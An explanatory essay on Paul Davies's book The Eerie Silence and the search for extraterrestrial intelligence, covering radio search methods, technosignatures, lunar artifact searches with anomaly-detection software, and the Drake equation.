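# Paul Davies's The Eerie Silence and the search for alien intelligence

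## What does The Eerie Silence say is wrong with the search for alien intelligence?

*The Eerie Silence* is a 2010 popular-science book by Paul Davies, an English physicist at Arizona State University, about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Astronomers began the search in 1960 and have carried it out mostly with radio telescopes. When the book came out, fifty years of searching had produced no confirmed detection. Davies thinks the searchers had fallen into imagining aliens as versions of themselves. He wants them to continue the radio searches and also look for technosignatures, which are observable traces of any technology, whether or not its makers meant anyone to see them.

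In the first chapter, Davies gives the history of the search and criticizes its method. In the middle of the book, he asks how easily life starts, how often intelligence follows, and what very old technology might look like, including machine minds. The last two chapters cover what would happen after a detection and what humans might send back. Some of the material came from a workshop Davies convened in Arizona in February 2008, where mainstream SETI researchers argued with philosophers, cosmologists and science fiction writers about what a "new SETI" would involve.

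### The committee that plans for a detection

Davies had also chaired the SETI Post-Detection Taskgroup since 2005, according to the World Science Festival's *Meet Paul Davies, The Man Who'll Greet the Aliens*, and he writes that the post made him think hard about SETI in general. The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an independent association of space specialists, set up the group in 2001 to plan what should happen if a search succeeded, for fear that events would move too fast after a confirmed signal for scientists to deliberate well. The group could only advise. Its membership list for February 2008, in the IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *SETI Post-Detection*, has 22 names, including the astronomers Martin Rees and Jill Tarter, the novelist Stephen Baxter and a member of the Vatican Observatory.

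Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010) summarizes the book's account of the Taskgroup's plan for responding to a signal. The discoverer first confirms that the signal is real, then tells the astronomical community, which informs the United Nations. The discoverer calls a press conference only after that. Davies expects a messier process, in which the news might leak or an astronomer from outside the field might go straight to the newspapers. "When it comes to post-detection policymaking, the Taskgroup is it," he writes. He is confident that governments have no secret plan, because they have shown no interest. The US Congress, for example, cancelled public funding for SETI in 1993.

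Mullen (2010), in a review also titled *The Eerie Silence*, reports that Davies expects the discovery of alien intelligence to hit religion especially hard. Davies would base any message from humans on mathematics and the laws of physics. He dismisses the plaques on the Pioneer spacecraft, which show a man with a raised hand, because a species without limbs could not understand the gesture.

The Academy replaced its earlier protocols on June 1, 2026. Under the IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should seek independent confirmation, promptly report a confirmed detection to the public and the UN Secretary-General, and send no reply while international consultations are pending. The rules are not legally binding, as Keith Cooper notes in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*.

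### How a radio search works

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison pointed out in *Nature* that the radio telescopes of the day could already exchange signals across interstellar distances. The following April, Frank Drake began listening for such signals in what he called Project Ozma. He used a 26-meter dish in Green Bank, West Virginia, tuned to 1,420 MHz, the frequency at which cold hydrogen gas emits, and pointed it first at Tau Ceti, a star eleven light years away. After half an hour of static he moved to a second star, Epsilon Eridani, and the pen recorder began to swing wildly, but the signal turned out to come from a secret military radar.

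Since then, searchers have mostly looked for narrow-band signals, which occupy a very small range of frequencies. They do so because no known natural source produces such signals, according to *SETI@home* (2025). A narrow-band signal also puts all its power into one channel, where it stands out against noise spread across the whole spectrum. Over the same period, receivers have gone from covering kilohertz of spectrum at once to covering gigahertz, in channels about 1 Hz wide.

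In a 2010 *Physics World* article, also titled *The eerie silence*, Davies describes the routine this equipment made standard. Astronomers point at a promising star for about half an hour and record a billion or more 1 Hz channels at once. Software picks out any continuous narrow-band source. If it finds one, the astronomers swing the telescope off the star to see whether the signal fades, swing it back to see whether it returns, and ask a distant observatory to look at the same spot. Drake did the first part of this by hand in 1960, which is how he began to suspect the radar.

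None of this had turned up an alien signal by 2010. The best-known reason to find that strange is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who made the remark behind it in 1950. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and more than ten billion years old. A civilization traveling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Stops along the way would make it slower, but *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 50 million to one billion years for exploring the whole disk, still well within the galaxy's age. A single expanding civilization at any point in that history would have been enough to explore the galaxy, yet nobody has found a sign of one.

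Davies distinguishes Fermi's puzzle, which is about the absence of alien visitors, from the absence of radio messages. In December 2009 he told Cooper (2009), in *Paul Davies*, an interview for the magazine *Astronomy Now*, that the lack of a message aimed at Earth did not surprise him at all, but that he might find it odd if the universe showed no signs of alien technology. The silence of the book's title is eerie to people who believe, as Davies does not, that the galaxy is full of radio traffic.

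### The charge of anthropocentrism

Anthropocentrism here means taking present-day humans as the model for what aliens would be and do. Davies concedes that this is natural, since humans are the only example anyone has. But he objects that the model keeps changing, and he argues this mostly from the history of SETI.

The choice of frequency is one example. In the 1960s a receiver could cover only a sliver of the spectrum, so researchers tried to guess which channel aliens would choose. Drake's hydrogen frequency was the popular answer. Others proposed multiplying it by π, on the theory that any scientist would recognize the number, or using *e* or the square root of 2. Researchers also debated whether the senders would correct for the motion of their planet or ours. The debate ended when receivers could take in millions of channels at once. Twenty or thirty years of human engineering had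 made the guessing unnecessary. Davies assumes that any civilization in a position to signal is probably at least a million years old, and he doubts that it would distinguish between human technology of the 1950s and of the 1980s.

Similarly, soon after engineers saw that lasers could be useful for communication, some SETI researchers began to argue that advanced aliens would prefer them to old-fashioned radio. A search for brief flashes of light began and still continues. Yet radio and laser communication were invented less than a century apart, a negligible gap on a scale of a million years.

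The guesses about alien society look worse, because they seem to follow the human concerns of their time. During the Cold War, many researchers reasoned that any species with powerful radio would also have nuclear weapons and would probably destroy itself within decades. This affected estimates of how many civilizations are broadcasting at any moment, which depend on how long each one lasts. After the Cold War the worry became sustainability, and people began to suggest that aliens would avoid powerful transmitters to save energy. Davies also gives an older example, from economics. H. G. Wells wrote *The War of the Worlds* in the 1890s, when wealth meant land, coal and cattle, and his Martians want the Earth for its resources. A century later, when Bill Gates was making his fortune from information, SETI theorists supposed that aliens would value information and send out probes to collect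 it. Davies asks what the theory will be in the 2090s.

Drake had already admitted much of this. He compared the signals humans send now with those of forty years earlier, which his generation had taken as perfect models of what other worlds might radiate, and wrote, "We were wrong." Davies complains that this admission had not changed what astronomers did.

This argument works better against forecasting alien politics than against using radio. Mullen reads the book as holding that advanced aliens would have no reason to bother with radio, since humans now send so much of their own traffic through optical fiber. But Davies told Cooper something close to the opposite. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and radio and light both travel well through the galaxy's dust and gas, so both remain sensible choices however advanced the sender is, just as people still use rope and wheels. On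 this view, a search can sensibly be based on physics, but not on what humans happened to want or build in a given decade.

The narrow-band assumption rests partly on physics, because nature does not make such signals, and partly on a guess that senders would pick the simplest scheme for beginners, much as terrestrial radio stations do. That guess still guides most of the work. Radio searches have concentrated on narrow-band emission since they began, according to *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026), which describes one of the exceptions. Broadband signals are harder to interpret because ordinary active stars also give off broadband radio noise, so astronomers must rule out every natural explanation before they can treat a detection as a sign of alien intelligence.

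One part of the charge is weaker than it was in 2010. Critics used to fault SETI for picking stars like the Sun, but a radio telescope also observes everything behind and around its target. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) modelled the stars within 1,229 pointings of one survey and counted 6,182,364, out to about 80,000 light years. The paper concludes that SETI surveys are much less anthropocentric than people often suggest. This seems right about the choice of stars, though only an enormously powerful transmitter would be detectable at the far end of that range. The count doesn't show whether astronomers are looking for the right kind of signal.

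### Why nobody would be calling the Earth

Davies's other main objection, which does not depend on psychology, is to the idea of a civilization beaming a message at us. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized this idea, but in the *Physics World* article Davies asks how such a civilization would know there was anyone to address.

Suppose an alien civilization is 500 light years away, which even optimistic SETI researchers would consider close. In 2010 its astronomers see the Earth of 1510. With good enough instruments they might make out agriculture or the Great Wall of China and guess that radio would come eventually, but they have no reason to start transmitting yet. Humans had been producing radio signals for about a century by 2010, so the earliest still had 400 years to travel. An immediate reply would take another 500 years and reach Earth around 2910. Mullen reports that Davies puts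 the aliens 1,000 light years away in the book, where they see the Earth of 1010 and have 900 years to wait for the first broadcast.

A reply from a star *D* light years away cannot arrive until 2*D* years after humans began broadcasting. Counting from around 1910, only stars within 50 light years could have answered by 2010, and the limit in 2026 is about 58. Davies says that searches up to 2010 had covered a few thousand stars within about 100 light years. A sphere with a radius of 50 light years has an eighth of the volume of one with a radius of 100, so no reply could have arrived yet from roughly seven in eight of those stars. Any civilizations around the nearest eighth would have had to notice faint leakage from Earth, and Davies points out that the largest antennas on Earth could not pick up a television transmitter at interstellar distances.

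The argument depends on the premise that senders wait for evidence of a listener. It would not apply to a civilization that signalled every planet with signs of life, in case someone there one day built a receiver, or to one that transmitted to nobody in particular.

### Beacons

Davies puts his hopes for radio in that second possibility. A beacon, in his sense, is a transmitter that sweeps its signal across many stars, like a lighthouse turning in the plane of the galaxy. Its builders need not know that Earth exists. It could also keep running for millions of years after they were gone, which makes it more likely that some beacon is operating while humans are looking. He thinks the alternatives are poor. Light takes too long to travel for a message aimed at Earth to be plausible, and finding a message sent between two other planets would take extraordinary luck unless the galaxy were crowded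 with such messages. Cooper, reviewing the book, finds the same preference for beacons in it.

Davies suggests that a beacon might be a monument, a work of art, a religious symbol, a cry for help or a warning. These are all human motives, and they fit poorly with his advice to stop viewing aliens through human eyes. But his argument requires only that somebody built a beacon at some time, for whatever reason.

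The standard search routine is badly suited to finding a sweeping beam, which would cross the Earth briefly and might not return for months or years. If the beam came round once a year, a half-hour observation would have about one chance in 17,500 of coinciding with it. An astronomer who did detect it would then move the telescope off the star and back again, find nothing, and be unable to tell the pulse from interference. A second observatory would find nothing either. Davies cites the "Wow!" signal, which Ohio State University's Big Ear telescope recorded for 72 seconds on August 15, 1977. It has never recurred, and he regards it as still unexplained.

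Davies would like a dedicated set of instruments to observe the star-rich part of the Milky Way, where the oldest stars are, for years. He did not expect anyone to pay for it, and search budgets are consistent with that. Thompson reports in *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard* that NASA spent $5.57 million on technosignature searches of every kind between 1994 and 2024.

Newer surveys have mostly tried to cover many stars. The system in *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) uses a South African telescope array while other astronomers are observing with it. It adds about 29,000 new stars a month and observes each for 290 seconds, for a total of some 2,300 star-hours a month. If every one of those stars had a beacon that swept past the Earth once a year, the astronomers could expect to catch one about every four months,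 and they would still have to confirm a signal they had seen only once.

### How much astronomers have searched

SETI astronomers had a simpler explanation for the silence, which Davies reports fairly. They thought they had not searched hard enough for long enough. A few thousand stars is a tiny fraction of the galaxy's 400 billion. Carrigan (2010), in a *Physics Today* review of *The Eerie Silence*, contrasts the book with a remark Jill Tarter made that year, comparing all the searches so far to one glass of water from the ocean. By 2019, Tarter was comparing them to a hot tub of water instead, according to Axios' *The search for life as we don't know it* (2019).

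The numbers have grown since. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, counts more than 200 searches since 1960 and no confirmed detection. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, covered about 70,000 stars in ten years with the Green Bank Telescope. Margot (2026) reports in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that the group collected 100 million candidate signals and traced every one to human technology. From this the group infers, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a transmitter the search could detect. The detection threshold is $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts for a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions, and far less for one that focuses its power into a beam.

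Other projects are collecting data faster than anyone has analyzed it. The MeerKAT system has processed more than 1.2 million pointings since 2022, though Breakthrough Listen's *Scaling Up the Search with MeerKAT* notes that these include repeat visits to the same targets. Universe Today's *SETI Researchers Double-Checked 1 Million Objects for Signs of Alien Signals* reports that a similar system on the Very Large Array in New Mexico observed over 950,000 fields in eleven months, but that the first test of its software covered only 511 stars.

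The totals are still minute compared with everything that astronomers might search. Researchers call the full range of possibilities the "cosmic haystack", which includes every combination of direction, distance, frequency, signal strength and other properties that a transmission might have. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) estimates that a survey planned for the Allen Telescope Array in California, the instrument on which Davies and others had pinned their hopes in 2010, would cover between $5 \times 10^{-21}$ and $3 \times 10^{-20}$ of it. Other large modern surveys cover fractions of about the same order of magnitude. The exact fraction depends on how big one decides the haystack is, so it should not be given much weight on its own. The UCLA limit is more informative, but it applies only to powerful transmitters that were broadcasting in a narrow band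 when the telescope was pointed at them. Beacons detectable only once a year could be running at far more than one star in 16,000, and the group would most likely have missed them.

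## What should be searched for besides radio messages?

Instead of waiting for a message, Davies proposes looking for signs of alien technology in any data that scientists already collect. In his *Physics World* article, *The Eerie Silence*, he suggests watching for "the anomalous absence of something that should be there", or the presence of something that should not be. He told Cooper that the searcher is like a detective at the scene of a death who does not yet know whether there was a culprit.

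*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Wright, 2021) notes that scientists proposed searches for things other than radio messages in 1960, the year of Drake's first observations. Ronald Bracewell suggested looking for alien probes in the solar system, and Freeman Dyson suggested looking for waste heat around other stars. Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the field stayed narrow because its funding was small and narrow, not because SETI researchers lacked imagination.

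Davies contributed mostly by broadening the search. In *The Search for Alien 'Footprints'*, Hsu quotes him as wanting to spread the burden from a few radio astronomers to scientists of every kind. Davies's journal article *Footprints of alien technology* (2012) considers the biological, geological and physical traces that a very old alien visit might have left.

### Davies's examples

Davies told Cooper that the examples in the book, such as missing magnetic monopoles and cosmic strings, were "illustrative rather than serious suggestions". But astronomers have searched for some of the things he mentions.

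The best-known candidate is the Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of material that a civilization needing vast amounts of energy might build around its star to catch most of the light. The material would warm up and glow in the infrared. Searches had found none by 2010, and Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, still knows of no definite detection. The lack of detections is hard to interpret. Corbet suspects that nobody builds Dyson spheres because nobody needs the power, and notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, cites work suggesting that a swarm would not last long without maintenance. If so, we can learn little from the searches about civilizations that have died out.

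A smaller civilization might still pollute its air. Davies proposed checking the spectra of Earth-like planets for industrial chemicals and other odd molecules once telescopes were good enough. Wright cautions that even chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged Earth's ozone layer, might look like a mixture of natural gases in a spectrum.

Davies mentions the Earth-Sun Lagrange points L4 and L5, which lie on the Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of and behind the planet. He writes that a probe there could keep pace with the Earth without correcting its orbit. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) disagree in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*. They think sunlight pressure would push a probe 1 to 10 meters across out of place unless it had some propulsion, which would mean only working probes could still be there.

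Nuclear waste looks like a better marker. Any plutonium present when the Earth and Moon formed decayed long ago, so a deposit found today would need a more recent source. But plutonium-239, which reactors burn, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so practically none would survive two million years. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of about 80 million years, but reactors make very little of it.

Spent uranium leaves a more durable trace. In 1972 scientists found that ore from Oklo, in Gabon, had too little of the fissile isotope uranium-235, as spent reactor fuel does. The cause was a natural reactor that ran about two billion years ago, when uranium-235 was common enough for ore to sustain a chain reaction by itself. Vidal and colleagues credit Davies with the point that if the Oklo reactor had been much younger, it could not have been natural.

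The monopole example is the most far-fetched. A monopole would be a particle with a single magnetic pole. Theory predicts that the Big Bang made them in large numbers, yet nobody has detected one. Cosmologists usually explain this by inflation, a burst of expansion in the first split second that spread the monopoles too thinly to find. Davies offers an alternative he calls "highly fanciful", in which somebody used them as fuel. A north and a south monopole would annihilate each other, and if each had the predicted mass of $10^{15}$ protons, one pair would release about 300,000 joules, roughly the food energy in an egg.

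Davies also suggests that aliens could have written a message into the DNA of microbes, which would keep copying and repairing it. Laboratories are sequencing genomes anyway, so he thinks a program to check them for messages would cost next to nothing, though he told Cooper that the chances of success were incredibly slim. Vidal and colleagues cite several attempts since 1979 to find such a message and consider them unconvincing. Davies notes that some genes have hardly changed in a billion years, but those genes have lasted because organisms with damaged copies tend to die out. A message that did nothing for its host would have no such protection, and mutations would gradually scramble it.

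### When a visit would have happened

Most of these traces would have to be very old. Earth-like planets may have existed billions of years before the Earth did, and Davies argues that, without a reason to think otherwise, we should assume civilizations were about equally likely to arise at any time since. If there was one visit, at a random moment in the solar system's 4.5 billion years, the chance that it fell within the last 10,000 years is one in 450,000. Davies thinks it more realistic that civilizations have become more frequent over time, but that would still put the likely date tens or hundreds of millions of years ago.

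Davies takes one scenario for such a visit from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who modelled migration between stars. In Davies's account, some communities settle while others move on, and the fastest movers form a wave at the frontier. A wave might have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left only mines, waste and abandoned equipment, which would be one way to resolve the Fermi paradox.

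The long timescale also favors looking for artifacts over listening for signals, because an artifact can remain until someone finds it. Crawford gives an optimistic example in which one technological species arises in the galaxy every year and each lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist now, but some ten billion would have existed in total.

Earth is a poor place to look for artifacts left by alien visitors. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that artifacts more than about four million years old are unlikely to be found here, because weather and plate tectonics destroy them. If a visit was equally likely at any time in Earth's history, the chance that it happened within the last four million years is only about 1 in 1,100.

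### The Moon study

In *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, Davies and Wagner (2013) proposed searching for such artifacts in photographs from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which has circled the Moon since 2009 and can capture details as small as half a meter. Robert Wagner was an undergraduate who worked on the images at Arizona State University.

They chose the Moon partly because it is close, so a search costs far less than one on Mars. The Moon also hardly changes. Meteorites are the only major source of erosion, and a seismometer left by Apollo 12 detected only about one grapefruit-sized impact a month within 350 km. An object a few tens of meters across could take hundreds of millions of years to disappear under the dust. Because the Moon is geologically quiet, any heat, magnetism or radioactivity from a working device would stand out.

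Davies and Wagner considered four classes of artifact:

- Messages for a species from Earth to find. A recent visitor might leave a capsule near a conspicuous crater such as Tycho. A visitor who wanted the message to last hundreds of millions of years would have to bury it, with a beacon detectable through several meters of soil, perhaps at a pole or at the point directly below the Earth.
- Scientific instruments, such as a probe to record the development of life on Earth. Dust would coat one within a few hundred years, so the best clue to a working instrument would be its power source. Sharp images of the lunar poles, where some places have almost constant sunlight, showed no obvious solar arrays.
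- Trash, from spent fuel to landing stages. Lava tubes would preserve it almost indefinitely, but nobody can inspect the inside of a lava tube from orbit.
- Changes to the landscape from mining, quarrying or construction. After some millions of years a round mine might look like a crater, while a rectangle or a spiral would be easier to recognize.

The timing argument makes photographs less promising than they first appear. Davies and Wagner say the best hope is a visit within the last few million years, and that a message built to last a hundred times longer would probably leave nothing visible on the surface. They call the likelihood of finding any trace "exceedingly low".

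Someone would also have to look at all the pictures. Each has about 500 megapixels, and a person needs 30 to 60 minutes to search one well enough to spot something like a small lander. Davies and Wagner expected about a million images by the time the camera had covered the whole Moon. That makes 500,000 to 1,000,000 hours of work, or 250 to 500 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. They recommended recruiting large numbers of amateurs online.

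Wagner had also written software that processed about 200 images an hour and would finish the job in about seven months of continuous running. But it looked only for pits, and a human still had to judge the results. Such software finds only what its programmer describes, so using it to find artifacts would require guessing what aliens build, which is the anthropocentrism Davies wanted to avoid.

### Software that looks for anything unusual

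Machine learning has since removed part of that obstacle. Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Anomalous Features in Ultra-Large Planetary Remote Sensing Datasets*, trained a neural network on 52 million small squares of the lunar surface, each 64 pixels on a side, without labelling what any of them contained. The network compresses each square into a short code and then tries to redraw the square from the code. Since nearly everything it trained on was ordinary ground, it redraws ordinary ground well and unusual things badly. The anomaly score is

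$$a(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mu\|^2$$

where $x$ is the original square, $\hat{x}$ is the redrawn one and $\mu$ is the code. A square scores high if the redrawing is poor or if its code is far from the typical ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The program takes ten seconds per image. The archive has grown to more than two million images. Lesnikowski and colleagues estimated that a single graphics processor could scan all of them in about 173 days, or a hundred processors in two days.

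Landers were much harder to find than fresh craters and volcanic pits. Lesnikowski and colleagues tested the program on sites they already knew. They scored it by average precision, which measures how far real finds outrank false alarms. The program did 327 times better than chance for fresh craters and 239 times better for volcanic pits, but only 6.8 times better for the Apollo 16 lander and 2.2 times better for Surveyor 3, a probe about 3 meters across. A lander fills little of a square and looks much like a boulder. The average precision for Apollo 16 was about 0.0001, which means, very roughly, that a person would have to check 10,000 flagged squares for each one that contained the lander.

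Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies*, name Davies and Wagner as an inspiration. They ran their machine-learning program on images of 13 landing and crash sites, where its average precision was three times better than chance. It also picked out two natural formations that enthusiasts had noticed earlier, in the craters Plaskett and Paracelsus C. The one in Plaskett is an outcrop of bedrock that sheds boulders, and the one in Paracelsus C includes two angular boulders, most likely left over from an impact. Kelahan and colleagues plan a global map of anomalies but have not yet made it.

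Other groups have had similar results with known hardware. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes four methods that succeeded at the Ranger 6 crash site and three Apollo sites. *VAD4Space* (2026) suggests that some detectors of this kind could run on an orbiter or rover.

None of this has produced an alien artifact. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, report that nobody has found even a candidate on the surface of another body in the solar system, or calculated a limit on how many there could be. They want to use anomaly detectors alongside programs trained on satellite pictures of old human structures, such as Inca terraces. Archaeologists already find ruins this way, but Henrique and colleagues accept that searching for aliens this way amounts to looking for other versions of ourselves.

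### How much a failed search shows

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu worked out how confident a failed search should make anyone. Suppose that astronomers search a fraction $f$ of some region, with instruments sharp enough to see any artifact there, and find nothing. If they began by thinking that an artifact was as likely as not, the probability that the region has none becomes

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{1}{2-f}$$

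An unsearched region stays at 50% and a completely searched one reaches 100%. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu made these estimates in 2011 for probes 1 to 10 meters across:

| Region | Fraction searched | Probability of no probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1 | at least 0.75 |
| Moon | at most 0.5 | at most 0.65 |
| Mars | at most 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt, Lagrange points | at most 0.001 | about 0.5 |

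They chose a starting probability of 50% for simplicity. Someone who started at one in a thousand would consider a probe very unlikely in every row, whatever the search had covered.

The Orbiter has taken far more pictures since then, but this does not bring the Moon's fraction to 1. The formula assumes that a sharp enough picture reveals any artifact in it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu warn that a 10-meter satellite and a 10-meter boulder would look similar, and the poor scores for the Apollo landers support this. Vidal and colleagues say that a systematic search of the lunar images has not yet been done. Davies was more confident about Mars. He told Cooper that it was pretty well surveyed, down to a meter or so, and that people would spot anything peculiar. But Vidal and colleagues list images that sharp for only about 1% of the Martian surface.

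### Should cost decide what to search?

Davies and Wagner defend long shots like these with a general rule. They would choose databases mainly by how little they cost to search, and much less by how plausible it is that they contain anything, because little is lost when a nearly free search fails.

This seems right about running a program over existing data, especially since nobody can say which kind of trace is most likely. But it leaves out the work of examining each anomaly the program finds. The less plausible the search, the larger the share of anomalies that will be false alarms.

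Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how bad this gets. Davies explains it in chapter 1 of *The Eerie Silence* with a bottle of milk on his doorstep. The milkman comes almost every day, so he is the obvious explanation. To believe that a generous neighbor left it, Davies would want further evidence, such as the name of her dairy on the bottle. For an artifact $A$, a natural cause $N$ and evidence $E$, the rule is

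$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid N)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(N)}$$

The odds that the evidence came from an artifact rather than from nature are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely an artifact would be to produce it than nature would.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is one chance in 1,000 that the Moon has a single visible artifact. The surface divides into about 37 billion squares 32 meters on a side, so the odds for any particular square are about 1 in 37 trillion. Now imagine a detector far better than the real ones, which always flags an artifact and flags only one natural square in a million. A flag multiplies the odds by a million, to 1 in 37 million. (As a check, the detector would flag about 37,000 natural squares, and there is one chance in 1,000 that an artifact is among them.)

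If a closer look shows right angles, and these are 1,000 times more likely on an artifact than on a flagged rock, the odds that the object is an artifact improve to 1 in 37,000. It would take two more independent tests of the same strength, perhaps of the object's chemistry and isotopes, to reach 27 to 1 in favor.

Someone who started at one chance in ten would need about a hundred times less evidence. Davies admits that nobody knows the right prior probability for alien civilizations. Priors can also be badly wrong. Davies cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought it more likely that professors would lie about a meteorite than that stones would fall from the sky. Reports of meteorites became much more believable once astronomers knew that the solar system is full of rubble.

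So the cost rule works only if the cost includes the follow-up. Looking at 37,000 flagged squares for a minute each would take about 600 hours, which is manageable. Landing a spacecraft beside even a few of them would be expensive, and plausibility matters a great deal at that stage. Wright treats cost as one of nine considerations for comparing searches, along with how ambiguous the sign would be and whether the work has other benefits. The lunar programs have such benefits because geologists already want to find pits and fresh craters.

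### Is "look for anything odd" testable?

Bayes' rule requires estimates of how likely the evidence would be with and without aliens, and nobody can provide either for an unspecified oddity made by unspecified aliens. Wright similarly argues that a failed search for a particular technology can set an upper limit on how much of it exists, but a search for anomalies in general has no obvious quantity to limit. He still thinks a general search may be the best protection against human bias.

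Oddities have a poor record as evidence of aliens. Vidal and colleagues recall that astronomers briefly suspected quasars and pulsars were artificial. They also describe a current dispute over photographic plates from Palomar Observatory in California. A plate from April 12, 1950, seven years before the first satellite, shows nine points of light that are missing from another plate taken within half an hour. Critics argued in 2024 that the points could be flaws in the emulsion. Villarroel and colleagues, who had found the points, reported in 2025 that such flashes are rarer inside the Earth's shadow. Sunlight glinting off objects in orbit would explain that pattern, but flaws in the plates would not. Watters and colleagues challenged the shadow result in 2026. The dispute is unsettled, but the claim about the shadow is specific enough for others to check.

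Davies's idea that aliens harvested magnetic monopoles could become specific in the same way. He told Cooper that harvesting would be a more sensible explanation if our region of space had unusually few monopoles. Inflation, by contrast, should have thinned them out everywhere. But physicists would first have to find some monopoles.

Crawford prefers to search lunar soil for microscopic debris from alien technology. He expects any civilization that works in space to produce debris, and starlight to push the finest specks out into the galaxy. Some would eventually settle on the Moon, even if the civilization that made them never visited the solar system. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) argues that searching a cubic meter of lunar soil could begin to set limits on how many technological civilizations have existed in the galaxy. If the search found nothing, researchers would have to estimate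 how much dust a civilization makes and how much of it survives the journey to calculate such a limit.

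## What does the silence imply about how rare life and intelligence are?

Whether the silence should surprise anyone depends on how many civilizations there ought to be. When Frank Drake began his radio search, he wrote down what is now the standard way of estimating that number, the Drake equation:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $N$ is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that can communicate now. The ranges below are from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), who thought they roughly fitted current knowledge.

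| Factor | Meaning | Range in Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| $f_p$ | fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| $n_e$ | Earth-like planets per planetary system | 0.1 to 1 |
| $f_l$ | fraction of those planets where life begins | practically 0 to 1 |
| $f_i$ | fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| $f_c$ | fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
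| $L$ | years that a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Astronomers can roughly measure the first three factors. In his *Physics World* article, Davies put $f_p$ above one half and expected NASA's Kepler telescope to help with $n_e$. But nobody has a credible theory of how life began, so nobody can say how likely it was. That leaves $f_l$ unknown, and a product can't be more certain than its least certain factor. Davies told Cooper that this makes the equation "completely meaningless". Yet Mullen reports that Davies uses the equation in the book to estimate that the galaxy could have 10,000 civilizations capable of radio communication, a number that should carry little weight by his own argument.

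### A fluke or a cosmic imperative

Two Nobel-winning biologists took the extreme positions on how common life is. Jacques Monod thought life was a fluke we should not expect to find repeated elsewhere. Christian de Duve called it "a cosmic imperative", meaning that it arises almost anywhere with the right conditions. Most scientists held views close to Monod's when SETI began, but by 2010 many astrobiologists were closer to de Duve's.

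Davies attributes the change to fashion. Astronomers had found hundreds of planets, and biologists had found microbes in places they once thought uninhabitable, but all those microbes belong to the same family tree as humans. They show how far life can spread once it exists, but not how easily it starts. Davies finds nothing in physics or chemistry that would make life inevitable. The sequences of building blocks in life's molecules look random, yet rearranging them can ruin the whole system. He allows that some law of increasing complexity might be at work.

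Uncertainty this large suggests that civilizations are either very common or extremely rare. Suppose the galaxy has 10 billion Earth-like planets. If life begins on one in a thousand, ten million planets have it. If the odds against it are a trillion trillion to one, a figure Davies uses for the case in which life is a fluke, Earth is probably the only inhabited planet in the galaxy and well beyond. For the galaxy to have only a handful of inhabited planets, the chance would have to be close to one in 10 billion, and there is no particular reason why it should be.

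Sandberg and colleagues estimated how often life begins on habitable planets. They centered their estimate on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This gives a 50% chance that life begins on most habitable planets, a 42% chance that it begins on fewer than one in 10 billion, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, unlike Davies, think the Drake equation is useful if one keeps track of the uncertainty instead of multiplying best guesses. They illustrate this with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives one civilization per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy look practically impossible. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time, because a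 few low draws can make the product tiny.

With the ranges in the table, Sandberg and colleagues get an average of 27 million civilizations per galaxy, because a minority of cases have enormous numbers. They also get a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These percentages depend heavily on the range of 50 orders of magnitude, which is a judgment about how poorly chemists understand life's origin. The general conclusion is more robust. When they set every factor except $f_l$ to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of an empty galaxy was still 41%.

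### Looking for a second origin on Earth

Davies thinks we can learn about $f_l$ by studying life on Earth. If life starts readily in Earth-like conditions, it should have started many times here. Descendants of another origin might survive as a shadow biosphere of unfamiliar microbes, perhaps including some built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Biologists could easily have missed them, because laboratory tests target the biochemistry of known life.

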